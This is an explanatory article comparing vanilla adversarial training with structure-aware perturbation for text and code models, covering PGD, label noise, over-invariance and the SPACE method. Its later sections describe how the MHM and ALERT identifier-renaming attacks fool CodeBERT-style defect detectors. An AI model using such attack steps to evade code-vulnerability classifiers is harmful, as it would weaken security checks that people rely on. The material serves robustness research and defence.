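# Adversarial training on every token versus structure-aware perturbation

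## Adversarial training on text and what it assumes

Adversarial training means training a machine-learning model on inputs that an algorithm has altered to make the model err. The model learns to give the same answer on the altered input as on the original. Researchers first used the method on image classifiers, which could mislabel a picture after a change to its pixels too faint for a person to notice. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) applied it to text in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*. They aimed more to improve accuracy on ordinary inputs than to defend against attackers, and later work has pursued both aims.

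Changing a single token (a word, part of a word or symbol that the model reads) can reverse the meaning of a sentence or break a program. Vanilla adversarial training, the simplest version of the method, nevertheless perturbs every token of the input and limits only the total size of the change. Structure-aware versions use syntax or semantics to limit the perturbation to changes that should not alter the correct answer. Researchers have compared the two approaches on source code, sentence classification, translation and several other tasks.

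### Tokens, embeddings and the min-max objective

A language model first splits its input into tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word or a variable name such as `userCount` may be several. The model then uses a lookup table to replace each token with an embedding, a list of d numbers that represents the token in every later calculation. An input of n tokens becomes an n-by-d array, X.

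Tokens are discrete. No token lies one hundredth of the way from `<` to `<=`, so a search that makes small changes cannot operate on the tokens themselves. It can operate on X, because the numbers in X can change by any amount. A perturbation δ is an array of the same shape as X, and the model receives X + δ instead of X.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied adversarial training as a min-max problem, and the papers on text took over that form. Write θ for the model's parameters, y for the label and L for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. For embeddings the objective is then

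min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, X + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the highest loss that any permitted perturbation can cause on one example. E averages this worst-case loss over the training data, and the outer minimum means that training looks for the parameters that make the average as low as possible. The size of δ, written ‖δ‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and ε is the perturbation budget. When ε is zero, the objective is the same as in ordinary training.

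Training alternates between two steps, which Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) describe in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*. The first step takes a batch of labelled examples and finds the worst perturbation of each for the current model. The second adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed inputs, treating the perturbations as fixed. Danskin's theorem supports treating them this way, because it shows that the slope of a maximum equals the slope of the underlying function at the point where the maximum occurs. Neural networks do not meet the theorem's convexity condition, so it can guide the method for them but does not prove it correct. Miyato and colleagues minimised the sum of the adversarial loss and the ordinary loss on the unaltered input.

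### The inner search, with numbers

The standard method for the inner maximum is projected gradient ascent, usually called projected gradient descent (PGD) in the literature. The search starts with δ at zero or a small random value, then repeats three operations a few times.

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to δ. It has one entry for each number in δ, and the entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that number rises.
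2. Divide g by its own size, multiply by a step size α, and add the result to δ. Because of the division, every step has length α however steep the loss is.
3. If δ has become larger than ε, replace it with the nearest point of the ball of radius ε. For a ball centred on zero, that means multiplying δ by ε/‖δ‖.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, write the update as

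δₜ₊₁ = Π( δₜ + α · g(δₜ) / ‖g(δₜ)‖ )

Each repetition requires a full forward and backward pass through the network, so the number of steps stays small. Random noise of the same size would take less computation, but it hardly raises the loss on average because, as Miyato and colleagues point out, a random direction in a space with very many dimensions is almost at right angles to the gradient.

Suppose an input has three tokens, `i`, `<` and `n`, with two-dimensional embeddings, and that the budget ε is 0.7 and the step size α is 0.42. Suppose the gradient is (0, 3) at `i`, (6, 0) at `<` and (−2, 0) at `n`. Its size is √(9 + 36 + 4) = 7, so the first step multiplies every entry by 0.42/7 = 0.06. The resulting δ has size 0.42, which is within the budget, so the projection does not change it. Suppose also that the loss is locally linear, a simplification Zhu and colleagues also make, so that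 the gradient is the same at the new point. The second step then doubles the size of δ to 0.84, which exceeds the budget, so the projection multiplies every entry by 0.7/0.84, or five sixths.

| Token | Gradient | After step 1 | Step 2, before projection | Step 2, after projection | Size of shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `i` | (0, 3) | (0, 0.18) | (0, 0.36) | (0, 0.30) | 0.30 |
| `<` | (6, 0) | (0.36, 0) | (0.72, 0) | (0.60, 0) | 0.60 |
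| `n` | (−2, 0) | (−0.12, 0) | (−0.24, 0) | (−0.20, 0) | 0.20 |

The budget limits the square root of the sum of the squared shifts, which is √(0.09 + 0.36 + 0.04) = 0.7, so the three shifts themselves can add up to 1.1. Each token's shift is ε times the size of its own gradient, divided by the size of the whole gradient. For `<`, this gives 0.7 × 6/7 = 0.6. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2018) gives the same formula for a single-step version of the search.

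The comparison sign therefore gets the largest share of the perturbation, only because the current model's loss is steepest there. The calculation does not account for whether an altered `<` still means "less than". This is a problem because the correct answer may well depend on a token to which the loss is very sensitive.

Li and Qiu (2021), in *TAVAT*, object that one ball around the whole sequence treats all tokens alike. They scale each token's perturbation by a factor equal to its size divided by the largest in the sequence. In the example, the factors would be 0.5 for `i`, 1 for `<` and 0.33 for `n`. This divides the budget more finely, but still according to sensitivity, and it favours tokens with steep gradients even more.

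Text length and embedding scale both affect comparisons between methods that use a shared budget. Each token moves less in a longer text. If all the gradients are equally large, each of n tokens moves by ε/√n, so a budget of 0.7 moves each token by 0.40 in a three-token text and by 0.07 in a hundred-token text. The effect of a given ε also depends on the scale of the embeddings. A model could make any perturbation of a fixed size negligible by learning very large embeddings, so Miyato and colleagues first rescale the embeddings to a fixed mean and variance. Zhu and colleagues do not require that step, so a value of ε from one paper need not carry over to another.

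### Perturbed vectors and real words

After the projection, the vector for `<` is 0.6 away from its starting point and most likely matches no entry in the table, so nobody could type it as input. Miyato and colleagues concluded that an attacker, who supplies text and cannot access the embedding layer, could not make these perturbations, and they offered the method purely as a regulariser, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Li, Wu and Zhao (2022), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension*, call the perturbed embeddings virtual adversarial examples, in contrast to actual ones, which consist of real tokens.

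An attacker who wants actual adversarial examples has to edit the text. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) sorts such edits into changes to characters (a swapped or missing letter), words (a synonym) and whole sentences (a paraphrase or an added distraction). Finding the worst edit is a combinatorial problem, since ten possible forms for each of twenty words give 10²⁰ sentences, with no continuous path between them. People perturb embeddings instead in large part because it is more convenient.

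Zhu and colleagues describe their embedding adversary as strictly stronger than a text-based one, since it can make changes that no text can express. This holds only if the text-based adversary's edits also fall within the perturbation limit ε. Swapping one word for another moves an embedding by the full distance between the two words' embeddings, which may exceed ε, so a model could withstand every perturbation within the limit and still fail when a word is replaced with a synonym.

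### The assumption about labels

The objective keeps the label y when the input changes to X + δ. This assigned label is the answer to the original input, while the true label is the right answer to the perturbed one. Training teaches the model correctly only if the two agree for whatever perturbation the search picks, so every perturbation in the allowed set must be label-preserving. Zhu and colleagues explicitly keep δ small to preserve the meaning and assume that the prediction should then stay the same. Miyato and colleagues also use a variant for unlabelled text, which replaces y with the model's own output on the unaltered input and relies on an assumption that is no weaker.

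*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) states the assumption formally. Let O be an oracle that returns the true label of any input, or a special mark if the input has none. The assumption is that O(x′) = O(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x. Let r(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that turns x into a member of a different class. The assumption fails once ε reaches r(x), because the ball of radius ε around x then contains at least one input with a different true label. Vanilla adversarial training normally uses one ε for all inputs, even though r(x) varies between them.

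Tramèr and colleagues worked with images of handwritten digits, which people can look at and label. Embeddings are harder to check because nobody can read a vector that lies between `<` and `<=`. The best available evidence is indirect, such as which real tokens lie nearby.

An ideal distance measure would always place inputs that share an answer closer together than inputs that do not. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the task itself, because anyone who had one could always label a new input correctly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. Distance between word embeddings falls well short of this standard. Miyato and colleagues note that a language model may give "good" and "bad" similar embeddings because they can modify the same nouns, although in a film review the two words usually indicate opposite labels.

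### A loop with one changed symbol

The problem is easy to see in program code, because a program's behaviour determines the right answer. Suppose a model classifies pieces of C code as defective or not defective, and one training example is the loop below. The loop is simplified from an example in MITRE's *CWE-193*, the entry on off-by-one errors in a public catalogue of software weaknesses.

```c
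char filename[60];
for (int i = 0; i < 60; i++) {
    filename[i] = 0;
}
```

The array has 60 slots, numbered 0 to 59, and the loop fills each of them once. The label is "not defective". Renaming the counter from `i` to `k` in all four places does not change what the program does, so the true label is unchanged and the assigned label, copied from the original, is correct. Changing `<` to `<=` makes the loop run once more and write to slot 60, which does not exist. The program may now crash or corrupt its memory, so its true label is "defective", but the assigned label is still "not defective".

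The harmless renaming changes four times as many tokens as the edit that introduces the defect, so a budget of one token would allow the defect but not the renaming.

In *Learning Off-By-One Mistakes* (2021), Sellik, van Paridon and colleagues used this kind of edit to create defective code. They took Java methods that they presumed correct, altered one randomly chosen comparison in each, and labelled the results defective. They acknowledged that altering a comparison has no effect if it is in code that never runs. Even an edit that normally creates a bug therefore does not always change the true label.

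### Constraints that draw on structure

A structure-aware method needs a set of changes that there is good reason to think are harmless, but it doesn't need a perfect measure of distance. The set may omit many other harmless changes. Researchers have defined it in several ways, sometimes combining them.

- **Positions.** Li and colleagues perturb only identifiers, the names that a programmer chooses for variables, functions and classes, and leave the language's keywords alone.
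- **Directions.** Sato and colleagues let a word's vector move only towards the vectors of existing words, while Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, restrict it to nearby words and discard the smallest shifts, so that only a few words in a sentence change.
- **Substitutes.** A method that edits real tokens can draw its replacements from a restricted list, for instance synonyms or words with similar embeddings.
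- **Consistency.** Li and colleagues apply one shared perturbation to every occurrence of a name, because a loop that declares `k` and then tests an undeclared `i` will not compile.

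## How a changed meaning misleads training

A perturbation that changes the true label, such as replacing `<` with `<=` in the array loop, can harm training in two ways. It can introduce label noise, where some training examples have wrong labels. It can also cause over-invariance, where the model learns to keep its answer even when a change should reverse it.

### Three perturbed examples against one real one

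Suppose a training set has three correct loops and one that writes past the end of its array, and the search moves all three correct loops to the defective loop's point in embedding space. The model then receives four identical inputs, three labeled "not defective" and one labeled "defective". It has to give all four the same probability p of being not defective.

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the assigned label. The total for the four inputs is

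−3 ln p − ln(1 − p)

The slope of the loss, −3/p + 1/(1 − p), is zero at p = 3/4, so a model that minimises the loss gives "not defective" a probability of 3/4. The right answer is "defective" for all four, because a program's behaviour depends on its text, not on where the search started. A model that gave "defective" a probability of 3/4 would have a total loss of about 4.4, compared with 2.2 for the wrong model.

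The real defective loop stays at its own point only if training includes unaltered inputs, as it does when Miyato and colleagues add the ordinary loss. Under the purely adversarial objective, the search would move the defective loop elsewhere too. No example at that point would then contradict the three wrong labels, and p would rise towards 1.

Careless annotation usually does less harm than the wrong labels a perturbation search can produce. If annotators mislabel a tenth of the examples at random, correct labels still outnumber wrong ones almost everywhere, so the most probable answer remains right. A perturbation search can concentrate wrong labels in one region, just across the true boundary from the examples it started with.

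### The label-noise argument

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, extend the idea to perturbations that only make the right answer less certain. They treat the true label of an input x as a probability distribution, P(Y|x), because people may disagree about, for example, a blurred photograph. They measure the gap between two such distributions by total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities.

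Suppose 90% of people would call a picture a cat and 10% a dog, and a perturbation changes the split to 70% and 30%. The total variation distance between the two splits is (0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2. If the assigned labels still follow the old split, at least one in five must be wrong on average.

The proof starts from an adversary that knows the true distribution and takes one gradient step of length ε in the direction that most reduces the probability of the label y. Dong and colleagues show that this step shifts the true distribution by at least a certain amount. The assigned labels do not shift, and the resulting mismatch sets a floor under the share of wrong labels. For a training set of N examples, that share is at least

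(ε/2)(1 − q)(σₘ/L) − (ε²/4)σ_M − √( ln(2/η) / 2N )

except with probability η. Here q is the quality of the clean data, defined as the average true probability of the labels. L limits how fast that probability can change near an input, while σₘ and σ_M are the smallest and largest curvature of the probability there. The last term allows for chance in a finite sample and shrinks as N grows.

The theorem assumes clean labels without errors, a probability that changes smoothly, and curvature that never falls to zero. Even under these assumptions, and leaving the sampling term aside, the floor is positive only while ε is below 2(1 − q)σₘ/(Lσ_M), so a larger budget does not always guarantee more noise. The floor also disappears when q is 1, meaning nobody could dispute any of the original labels.

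The assumption about the adversary is harder to accept, because in practice the current model guides the search for perturbations, and a perturbation can raise that model's loss without changing anything a person would notice. Dong and colleagues respond with a second theorem, which replaces the true distribution with an adversarially trained model that closely approximates it. Further terms are then subtracted from the lower bound to account for the approximation error. These terms also grow with ε, so the result is informative only if the approximation is very good.

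Some newer evidence suggests that ordinary perturbations alter meaningful features, at least in part. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), most images from a standard PGD attack kept their new, wrong label about 95% of the time under random image transformations. Images from an attack designed not to transfer to other models returned to their original label about 86% of the time. However, a model assigned these labels, and people might not see the new class in either set.

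*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) excludes label noise by definition, because it counts a perturbation as adversarial only if the true label stays the same. However, PGD cannot check whether its output meets that definition.

### Overfitting as evidence

The evidence for label noise comes mostly from robust overfitting, in which accuracy on perturbed test images peaks and then declines during long adversarial training, while accuracy on perturbed training images keeps rising. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows that the decline on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, is steeper at larger perturbation budgets. Dong and colleagues attribute the decline to wrong labels, which make a model rely more on chance patterns in its training data.

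In one experiment they perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, kept the original labels, and trained a new network on the fixed set in the ordinary way. The network overfitted markedly when the perturbation budget was 16/255 per pixel, but not when the images were unperturbed. Random Gaussian noise caused no overfitting even at 80/255, a level they chose to give similar test error. So not every disturbance of the input causes overfitting, but the experiment doesn't show whether the cause was images whose meaning had changed or images that were merely hard for the network.

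They then replaced the copied labels with probabilities from a previously trained robust model, adjusted on held-out data. With ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack fell from 47.35% at its peak to 41.42% at the end of training. With the new labels, it fell only from 49.05% to 48.80%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, the new labels reduced this drop from 5.04 percentage points to 0.12. Dong and colleagues did not ask people to label the perturbed images, so they never directly observed a wrong label.

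Two papers from 2026 trace robust overfitting to difficult examples, whose labels may be correct. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, compared the 10,000 CIFAR-10 images that networks found hardest during training with the 10,000 easiest. A larger perturbation budget greatly increased the error on the hard images and barely affected the easy ones. When the network began to fit the hard images, its accuracy on perturbed test images began to fall. Lee and colleagues conclude that the network had memorised the hard images, and they report better robustness after removing them or softening their labels. This account is compatible with label noise, because a hard example in their mathematical model is one close to the decision boundary. If that boundary is roughly right, a perturbation there is also more likely to change the true label.

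The results in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) are harder to reconcile with label noise as the main cause. Lee and Chung looked for training images that 60 robust models all got wrong, even at each model's best point in training. They found 8,979 such images for a small network architecture and 1,559 for a much larger one. A corrupted label would be just as wrong for the large network, so they attribute the failures to limited capacity. They prove that a network that cannot represent an image's relevant feature will fit random details of the image instead if the training labels are confident. Less confident labels suppress this effect.

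This gives a second explanation for the relabelling result. The new labels might help only because they are less confident than the copied ones, whether or not they are closer to the truth. Almost by definition, a perturbation that changes the true label creates label noise, but it is still unclear how much of the overfitting on images comes from such changes.

### Over-invariance

In the four-loop example, the model ends up giving a defective loop the answer for a correct one. Tramèr and colleagues study this kind of error and argue that a fixed budget makes it unavoidable if distance is a poor guide to meaning.

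The loop with `<=` differs from the original by fewer tokens than the loop with its counter renamed, so no budget ε counted in edited tokens can include the renaming and exclude the defect. If ε is large enough to include the renaming, training also teaches the model to treat the defective loop as correct. Lowering ε until it excludes the defect also excludes the renaming, so the model may change its answer when someone renames a variable.

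They tested the argument on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, because it was the only image task on which existing methods gave strong robustness. For each of 100 test digits, an algorithm searched for the most similar training image of another digit, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then changed the test digit to look more like that image, within a fixed budget. The algorithm did not use any of the models under test. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget.

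Forty evaluators each labelled 100 images, half of them unaltered. The evaluators all agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of evaluators chose the same new label. The researchers then compared the models' answers with the new human labels on images whose most common human label had changed.

| Permitted change | Images that people relabelled | Undefended model agrees with people | Adversarially trained model agrees with people |
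|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels, about 26 on average | 55% | 80% | 56% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% |

Pixel values range from 0 to 1, and the adversarially trained model in the table was trained with a budget of 0.3 per pixel. Only the middle row tests it within that budget, and the 0% in that row comes from just twenty or so images. The hand-made alterations changed the human label in 26% of cases at 0.3 and 88% at 0.4, so the algorithm missed many possible changes of meaning.

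The models in the table differ in design as well as in training, so a series of networks with one architecture and different training budgets gives a cleaner comparison. Agreement with people fell as the training budget rose, and even networks trained with small budgets did worse than an undefended one. The harm also extended to alterations larger than the training budget, although robustness itself hardly carries over to them. A network trained at 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on alterations of 0.3 and above.

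Another model was mathematically proven to give the original label for at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 algorithmic alterations of that size, it matched the original label 96% of the time but the human label only 63% of the time. On the 50 hand-made alterations, it matched the human label 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the model keeps the original label, and that label is wrong for many of the altered images.

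A model can be far too invariant and still score 99% on the ordinary MNIST test set, because the digits are centred and straightened and none of them resemble the altered images.

Tramèr and colleagues also added rotations and shifts, which they knew to be harmless, to the adversarial training. Agreement with people improved, but networks trained with large pixel budgets still did worse than an undefended one. This suggests that structure-aware training should replace unrestricted perturbations with harmless changes, since adding harmless changes to them did not undo the damage.

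### From pixels to tokens

All the experiments so far used images, and only some parts of the two arguments apply to text. The step from mismatched distributions to wrong labels holds for any kind of input because it is a fact about labels, but the lower bound of Dong and colleagues mostly does not apply. A given loop either overruns its array or doesn't, so q is 1 for clean programs and the bound guarantees nothing. The bound also assumes that the true answer changes smoothly with the input, whereas changing one symbol can flip a program's answer.

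Nobody can read a perturbed embedding, so to apply either argument to one, we could give it the meaning of the nearest real token. In the earlier numerical example, the search moved `<` by 0.6, which would turn it into `<=` only if the two embeddings were less than 1.2 apart and the gradient pointed roughly toward `<=`. Both conditions depend on the model, so a researcher would have to measure them.

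If `<=` lies outside the ball around `<`, the model can be over-invariant on real text only if its answer also stays constant beyond the ball. This is plausible, because in the digit experiments the invariance extended past the perturbation budget used in training.

Perturbing text is riskier than perturbing images in one respect, because slight changes to a sentence often alter its meaning considerably, as Dia, Barshan and Babanezhad (2019) observe in *Semantics Preserving Adversarial Attacks*. For images, Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 per pixel reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images. That is about three times the 8/255 that Dong and colleagues used in their main experiments, where most perturbations probably make the correct label less clear at worst.

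Robust overfitting may matter less for text. Dong and colleagues trained for 160 passes through the CIFAR data, while language models usually start from a pretrained network and need far fewer.

### Stopping at the model's boundary

One remedy limits how far a perturbation goes rather than which words it changes. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robustness of Language Models from a Geometry-aware Perspective*, start with an attack that replaces words in a sentence until the model changes its answer. They then restore the last word replaced, so that the model answers correctly again. They call the result a friendly adversarial example. An earlier method for images, which also used the word "friendly", stopped a set number of steps after the model's answer changed.

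The first model was trained only on sentences that had crossed the boundary, taken from SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. It fitted this training data almost perfectly but classified only about 15% of unaltered test sentences correctly. When the last word of each training sentence was restored, accuracy was about 93%, the same as with training on the original data.

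Since guessing would give about 50%, the first model had learned something close to the reverse of the task. The substitutions may have reversed the meaning of the sentences, but the same result could occur even if people saw no change in meaning. The attack selects words that the base model associates with the opposite label, so a new model trained on those words with the old labels would learn the associations backwards. Nobody relabelled the sentences to check whether their meaning had changed.

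The full method, geometry-aware adversarial training, combines losses on the original sentences, on embedding perturbations of those sentences, and on embedding perturbations of the friendly examples. For the embedding search, Zhu, Gu and colleagues mainly use FreeLB++, a variant of FreeLB that takes more steps and omits the projection onto the ball. The table gives SST-2 results with 30 search steps under TextBugger, an attack that alters both characters and words.

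| Word-substituted sentences added to training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 47.4% |
| Sentences past the boundary | 90.9% | 51.5% |
| Friendly examples | 92.7% | 53.8% |

Sentences past the boundary do much less damage here than in the first experiment, because the training set also contains the originals. They are the right comparison for the friendly examples because both sets train the model on substituted words, which would help against this attack wherever the search stopped. In that comparison, stopping early adds 1.8 points of clean accuracy, or about 16 of the 872 evaluation sentences, and 2.3 points under attack. On longer film reviews from IMDb, the whole method reduced the success rate of another word-substitution attack from 45.6% with FreeLB++ alone to 35.7%, but that comparison does not isolate the stopping rule. Robustness on SST-2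 was still rising slowly after ten passes through the data, so there was no sign of robust overfitting.

The method uses the model's own decision boundary, which can lie on either side of the true one. Suppose a review calls a film "never less than charming" and the attack can replace "never" with "often". The review is now negative, but a model that relies on the word "charming" still answers "positive", so the attack replaces "charming" too. The model then no longer predicts the original label, so the method restores "charming". The resulting friendly example reads "often less than charming" but is still labeled "positive".

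The opposite error occurs when a harmless synonym fools the model. Restoring the original word then removes a change that the model needed to learn to ignore. The rule therefore works best where the model already distinguishes the changes that matter from those that don't. An over-invariant model, whose boundary lies too far out, lets more wrong labels into training.

Zhu, Gu and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. To save computation, they generate the friendly examples once, before training, but the model's decision boundary moves as it learns. The embedding search that follows can also push a friendly example across the boundary again, and they leave stopping the search there to future work.

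## Source code: perturbing every token or only the names

Stopping a search early limits how far a perturbation can go, and researchers can also limit which tokens it reaches. Program code suits this second approach because its grammar separates the language's own words from identifiers, the names that programmers make up. Li and colleagues made the most direct comparison, training the same models with perturbations on every token and on identifiers only. They call the identifier-only method SPACE, short for Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Embeddings.

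SPACE outperformed all-token training on every task tested. But all-token training usually beat ordinary training, and SPACE could make larger perturbations overall. The experiments therefore don't show whether altering keywords held all-token training back, although that concern was a main reason for designing SPACE.

### Two objections to perturbing every token

Li and colleagues think vanilla adversarial training works well enough for ordinary language. But in code, they argue, a small change to a keyword's embedding could change what the program does and make the original label wrong. Changing `<` to `<=` in the array loop is a similar error, although `<` is an operator and not a keyword. SPACE does not perturb keywords, operators, numbers or punctuation.

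They also object that a search over every token would give the four occurrences of `i` in the loop four different vectors, which they think breaks the language's grammar.

This objection is weaker for vectors than for real tokens. A slightly shifted embedding of `i` is probably still nearer to `i` than to any other token. The models also add a position vector to each token's embedding, so the four occurrences already differ when they enter the network in ordinary training.

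### One perturbation for each name

SPACE stores one perturbation for each distinct name in a piece of code. If the tokeniser splits a name into several parts, its perturbation has one row of numbers for each part.

1. Set every name's perturbation to zero.
2. Copy each perturbation to all the places where its name occurs. All other tokens keep their original embeddings.
3. Run the model and compute two kinds of gradient, one for the model's parameters and one for each name's perturbation.
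4. Update each name's perturbation by one step of projected gradient ascent, with step size η and its own limit ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the model has run K times, then update the parameters once with the average of their K gradients.

Li and colleagues used three runs per example and averaged the gradients, following FreeLB. Because the perturbations start at zero, the first run uses the unaltered code, so a third of the training signal comes from clean input.

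Sharing a perturbation makes the search weaker. Suppose a name occurs three times and the gradients at the three places are (3, 0), (1, 0) and (−2, 0). The gradient for the shared perturbation is their sum, (2, 0), so all three copies move to the right, which lowers the loss at the third place. An all-token search would move the third copy to the left and raise the loss more with a perturbation of the same size.

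SPACE does not guarantee that labels stay correct, because some names have a fixed meaning. Li and colleagues count the names of functions, variables and classes as identifiers, and they describe no exception for names with fixed meanings. A programmer can safely rename a local variable, but replacing the C library function name `strcpy` with `strncpy`, or the reverse, can introduce or remove a defect, because `strcpy` copies a text of any length while `strncpy` stops at a given number of characters.

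### Accuracy on unaltered code

The experiments used two pretrained models. CodeBERT learned from code paired with descriptions in ordinary language, and GraphCodeBERT also receives information about how data flows between variables. Li and colleagues fine-tuned both for three tasks:

- In defect detection, the model decides whether a C function is vulnerable.
- In code search, it finds the function that matches a written query, in six programming languages. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which counts 1 if the right function comes first in the list, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on.
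- In code question answering, it writes an answer to a question about a piece of Java or Python. The F1 score measures how much of the answer overlaps with a reference answer.

All scores in the table are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Model | Ordinary training | Every token | Names only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection (accuracy) | CodeBERT | 62.08 | 64.85 | 66.01 |
| | GraphCodeBERT | 64.06 | 64.45 | 66.12 |
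| Code search (average of six languages) | CodeBERT | 69.3 | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| | GraphCodeBERT | 71.3 | 71.5 | 72.4 |
| Python questions (F1) | CodeBERT | 31.56 | 34.08 | 34.38 |
| | GraphCodeBERT | 33.52 | 34.52 | 35.25 |
| Java questions (F1) | CodeBERT | 29.20 | 30.02 | 30.66 |
| | GraphCodeBERT | 30.22 | 31.42 | 32.01 |

All-token training improved every score in the table, but its gains varied widely relative to SPACE's. It achieved 89% of SPACE's gain for CodeBERT on Python questions, but only about a fifth on code search. Among the individual languages in code search, it lowered the score only for PHP, by 0.2 points with each model.

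Li and colleagues ran each experiment once, with the same random seed, because they had limited computing power. The defect test set has about 2,700 functions, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.9 points from the choice of test functions alone. SPACE's advantage over all-token training was 1.16 points for CodeBERT and 1.67 for GraphCodeBERT, or roughly 32 and 46 functions. Neither difference would be convincing alone, but SPACE did better with both models in defect detection, in all six languages for code search and in both languages for question answering. Chance is unlikely to explain a lead in all 18 comparisons, even though they are not independent.

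The improvement over ordinary training is less certain, because another paper reports a higher baseline on the same data. Li and colleagues mislabel the defect data as Defects4J, a collection of Java bugs, but cite the paper that introduced Devign, a set of C functions that security researchers labelled by hand. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) also uses Devign, and reports 63.76% for CodeBERT with ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 62.08% in the table. Measured from 63.76%, the gain from all-token training shrinks from 2.8 points to 1.1, and the gain from SPACE from 3.9 to 2.3.

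The number of runs per example may also explain part of the improvement. Both adversarial methods run the model three times on each example before an update, while ordinary training runs it once. Li and colleagues also used three runs with random noise added to all tokens, without searching for harmful perturbations. CodeBERT's accuracy rose to 64.02%, a gain about half as large as SPACE's. They did not test three runs on unaltered code, which would have shown how much the noise itself contributed.

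### MHM and ALERT

To test robustness, Li and colleagues attacked their defect detectors with two methods that rename identifiers. *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced the older one, the Metropolis-Hastings Modifier (MHM). It repeatedly proposes a new name for an identifier and randomly keeps or rejects it, favouring names that lower the model's confidence in the right label. The program's behaviour stays the same, but the new names often look odd. When Yang and colleagues asked four programmers whether such names looked natural and kept the original meaning, MHM's names averaged 1.86 out of 5.

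Yang and colleagues designed the ALERT attack to choose more natural names. It splits a name such as `index2dict` into `index`, `2` and `dict`, then uses a pretrained code model to generate replacements that fit the context. For each occurrence of the name, it generates 60 candidates and keeps the 30 whose embeddings are most similar to the original's. The same programmers gave these names an average score close to 4.

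To decide which variables to rename first, ALERT hides each occurrence of a variable in turn, measures how far the model's confidence in the right label falls, and adds up the drops. A greedy search starts with the variable that has the highest total, tries each candidate name, and keeps the one that lowers this confidence most before moving to the next variable. If the model still answers correctly after the greedy search, a genetic algorithm tries combinations of new names, mixing and altering the most promising ones.

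To keep the program's behaviour unchanged, ALERT renames only local variables that the code defines and initialises. It replaces every occurrence of a variable and chooses only names that do not already appear in the code. It also skips variables that share a name with a field. These rules are stricter than SPACE's definition of an identifier, which includes function and class names.

*An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (Du, Wen and colleagues, 2023) compared five attacks and found that those with high success rates tended to be slow and to produce unnatural code. Replacement names predicted from context were the most natural, and random names were the least. Renaming identifiers inside `for` and `if` statements caused errors most often.

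Yang and colleagues also used ALERT for defence by adding its examples to the training data. GraphCodeBERT then correctly classified 89% of the ALERT examples that had previously fooled it in vulnerability detection. This result is not comparable with an attack success rate, because ALERT generated those examples against the old model and a new search against the retrained model could find different ones.

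### Random or optimised, all tokens or names

Li and colleagues separately varied which tokens they perturbed (all of them or only names) and how they chose the perturbation's direction (at random or by gradient search). The table shows GraphCodeBERT's accuracy on unaltered functions and the attacks' success rates. "ALERT, greedy" is the ALERT attack without its genetic algorithm.

| Training | Clean accuracy | MHM | ALERT, greedy | ALERT, full |
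|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.06% | 55.17% | 71.89% | 76.95% |
| Random, every token | 64.41% | 54.89% | 70.69% | 74.75% |
| Optimised, every token | 64.45% | 52.36% | 69.34% | 73.53% |
| Random, names only | 65.08% | 50.27% | 65.81% | 69.54% |
| Optimised, names only (SPACE) | 66.12% | 44.32% | 61.01% | 65.89% |

Restricting the perturbation to names lowered the success rate of the full ALERT attack by 5.2 points when the direction was random and by 7.6 when it was optimised. Optimising the direction lowered it less, by 1.2 points on all tokens and 3.7 on names. Even random noise on names protected the model better than optimised perturbations on every token. Clean accuracy followed the same order, though the differences were small. For GraphCodeBERT, an optimised all-token perturbation gained only 0.04 points over random noise.

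The model remained easy to fool. Its accuracy under the full ALERT attack was roughly 15% after ordinary training, 17% after all-token training and 23% after SPACE, while random guessing between the two labels would be right about half the time. Each estimate is the model's clean accuracy multiplied by the share of correct answers that survive the attack.

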